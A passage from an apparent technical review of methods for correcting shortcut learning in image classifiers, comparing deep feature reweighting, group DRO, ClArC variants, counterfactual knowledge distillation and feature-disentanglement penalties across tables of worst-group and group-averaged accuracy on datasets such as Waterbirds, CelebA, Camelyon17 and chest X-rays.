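Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on three of these four datasets. The two methods with the best average results both refit the final layer. Deep feature reweighting had a large lead on Waterbirds, probably because the validation images it uses there have balanced backgrounds.

Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the final layer and for the rest of the network. On datasets where spurious correlations were the main problem, balancing for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing for the rest of the network lowered it by 0.3. This supports the premise of last-layer retraining for those datasets. Where the main problem was rare attributes, balancing for the final layer did not improve worst-group accuracy, and balancing for the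 rest raised it by 1.1 points.

A method that raises worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One classifier finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 others, while a second finds 45 and wrongly flags 95. The second is more accurate on patients with the disease (90% against 60%), but only 32% of the X-rays it flags show the disease, compared with 75% for the first. Its average accuracy is also lower, at 90% against 97%.

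### Five datasets with very few exceptions

Even the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods with far fewer exceptions to learn from. They used these datasets:

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
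| Blond (CelebA) | Hair color | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor tissue | Color cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an egg cell in a rat's ovary | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matched in 98% of the images in one class and half of the images in the other. Each minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle images kept their natural proportions, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 images.

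Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset and then applied every method to that same network. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are versions of Class Artifact Compensation. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds generated images to the training data. The other methods received correct group labels. Each cell gives accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

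| | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
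| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
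| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest group-averaged accuracy in six of the nine cases. Its mean over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% for the uncorrected networks.

The comparison put deep feature reweighting and group DRO at a disadvantage. Deep feature reweighting works best with new images, but Delzer and Bender reused 32 training images to give every method the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the retrained layer hardly changed. On the follicle images, where the method had 93 images per group and the network had not memorized them, deep feature reweighting gained ten points and came within about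 one point of CFKD. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender used it to correct a network that had usually memorized the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and others introduced the winning method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), so the 2026 comparison is not independent in its case. The method works as follows:

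1. **Generate altered images.** A diffusion model changes each training image slightly until the classifier changes its prediction. For a face that isn't smiling, the change might be a smile or a bolder watermark.
2. **Ask a teacher whether the class really changed.** The teacher can be a human expert or another network. A face with a bolder watermark is still not smiling.
3. **Keep the images where it did not change.** They enter the training data with their original label, so the face with the bold watermark becomes a new example of "not smiling".
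4. **Retrain the classifier.** The generated images fill the minority groups and weaken the link between shortcut and label.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, and it can work even when the training data contain no exceptions. This is consistent with the limit that Lee and colleagues described, because the teacher provides the extra information. In the 2026 comparison, the teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data with groups of equal size. A developer who had such data could train on them directly, so the realistic alternative is to use an expert as the teacher. At the study's rate of four altered images per original, the expert would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000.

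In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared different teachers and image generators. On a version of Squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random lowered its accuracy to chance. On symmetric Camelyon17, their own generator raised group-averaged accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but none of three alternatives improved it.

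On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left group-averaged accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue looked right.

The 2025 paper's CFKD scores for the four symmetric datasets and the follicle images are identical to the 2026 scores, so the 2026 results do not independently confirm them. Its scores for deep feature reweighting differ from the 2026 scores by as much as nine points on the follicle images (73.3% against 82.7%).

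### Group labels from SpRAy

Correct group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It failed on both versions of Blond, where it often grouped faces by background color instead of gender. In the symmetric Camelyon17 data, it picked up a black bar across a few images instead of the color cast. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually outlined the clusters by hand. They also knew which shortcut to look for, which a developer might not.

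Even the usable labels were poor for some minority groups. In the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, and only six belonged there. The table shows group-averaged accuracy in percent with correct labels and then with SpRAy's labels.

| | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
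| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most scores fell, and the follicle classifier did worse with RR-ClArC than with no correction. But label errors can't explain all the changes. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, yet P-ClArC's score fell nine points on one version and RR-ClArC's rose seven on the other.

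The likely cause is the choice of settings. With two validation images in a minority group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the group-averaged accuracy by 12.5 points. In a symmetric dataset, a classifier that is right half the time on both minority groups has a 6% chance of getting all four of their validation images right. A search over 100 such classifiers would find about six that do so, if their errors were independent. RR-ClArC has the most settings to search, which helps explain why its results were so erratic. On the follicle images, P-ClArC would have scored 81.1% instead of 76.6% with a different way of calculating the shortcut's direction, but the worse version did better on the validation data.

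### A medical benchmark of feature disentanglement

A benchmark from February 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used much more data. Feature disentanglement is meant to store the core feature and the shortcut in separate parts of a network. The encoder turns each image into four numbers. Two are trained to predict the diagnosis and the other two to predict the shortcut, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the pairs. The benchmark compared three such penalties, based on distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It also included an adversarial method, which trains the encoder so that a second classifier can't recover the shortcut from the encoder's output.

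The researchers tested each method with and without rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations of label and shortcut. All the methods therefore needed labels for the shortcut. The first task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, with line thickness as the shortcut. The second was to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The third was to find drusen, deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. In each training set, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time.

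Each cell gives the AUC, in percent, on three test sets: the original one, one without any correlation, and one that reversed the correlation.

| | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Adversarial | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |
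| Distance correlation | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
| Mutual information | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 97 / 96 / 97 | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| MMD | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 97 | 82 / 82 / 77 | 99 / 97 / 93 |

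The benchmark paper recommends combining rebalancing with distance correlation, which two of its authors had already advocated. The combination did best overall, but most of the benefit on X-rays came from rebalancing. With the correlation reversed, rebalancing alone scored 84 and the combination 85, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Distance correlation without rebalancing scored only 49. The combination had a clear advantage only on the eye scans, where the shortcut was artificial.

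The methods differed more in the features they learned than in their scores. On a balanced set of X-rays, a simple classifier used the two numbers meant for the diagnosis to predict the patient's sex with 85% accuracy after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination (chance is 50%). Without rebalancing, the mutual information method removed the shortcut about as well as the combination, but it took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with three for the combination.

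Almost none of the methods lowered the AUC on the original test sets, and several raised it by nine points on X-rays. However, the scores in the table don't show whether removing a shortcut lowers the AUC on data like the training data, because the researchers created the 95% correlation by resampling the training data and did not resample the original test sets to match.

The benefit also depended on the strength of the correlation. On test digits with the correlation reversed, no method did much better than standard training when the shortcut had matched the label in 85% or fewer of the training images. At 95%, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30. A benchmark with a mild correlation could therefore make good and bad methods look alike.

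### The minority group and the starting network

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is much lower when the training set has no exceptions, meaning birds on mismatched backgrounds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that standard training fell from 64.9% when backgrounds matched 95% of the training birds to 46.4% when they matched all of them. Learning from Failure fell from 79.1% to 61.5%. It still had a 15-point advantage over standard training with no exceptions to learn from, so part of its benefit must come from something else, perhaps the extra weight it gives to the rarer class.

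The kind of examples in the minority group matters as well as their number. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a method that scored slightly below a competitor, PDE, in worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA test. When the researchers changed the composition of the minority group, blond men, PDE's accuracy fell by about 34.7% and the new method scored higher. They designed their method for this kind of change, so the test favors it, but the result shows that a high score on one sample of blond men may not carry over to another.

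Pretraining can change both the scores and the gaps between methods. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently as pretraining datasets became larger and more varied. Bender and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the symmetric Camelyon17 data with a linear classifier on the features of UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. Before any correction, group-averaged accuracy was 55.3% with the ResNet-18 and 70.6% with UNI. CFKD led deep feature reweighting by 6.8 points with the ResNet-18 but only 1.6 with UNI, whose features left less for either method to correct.
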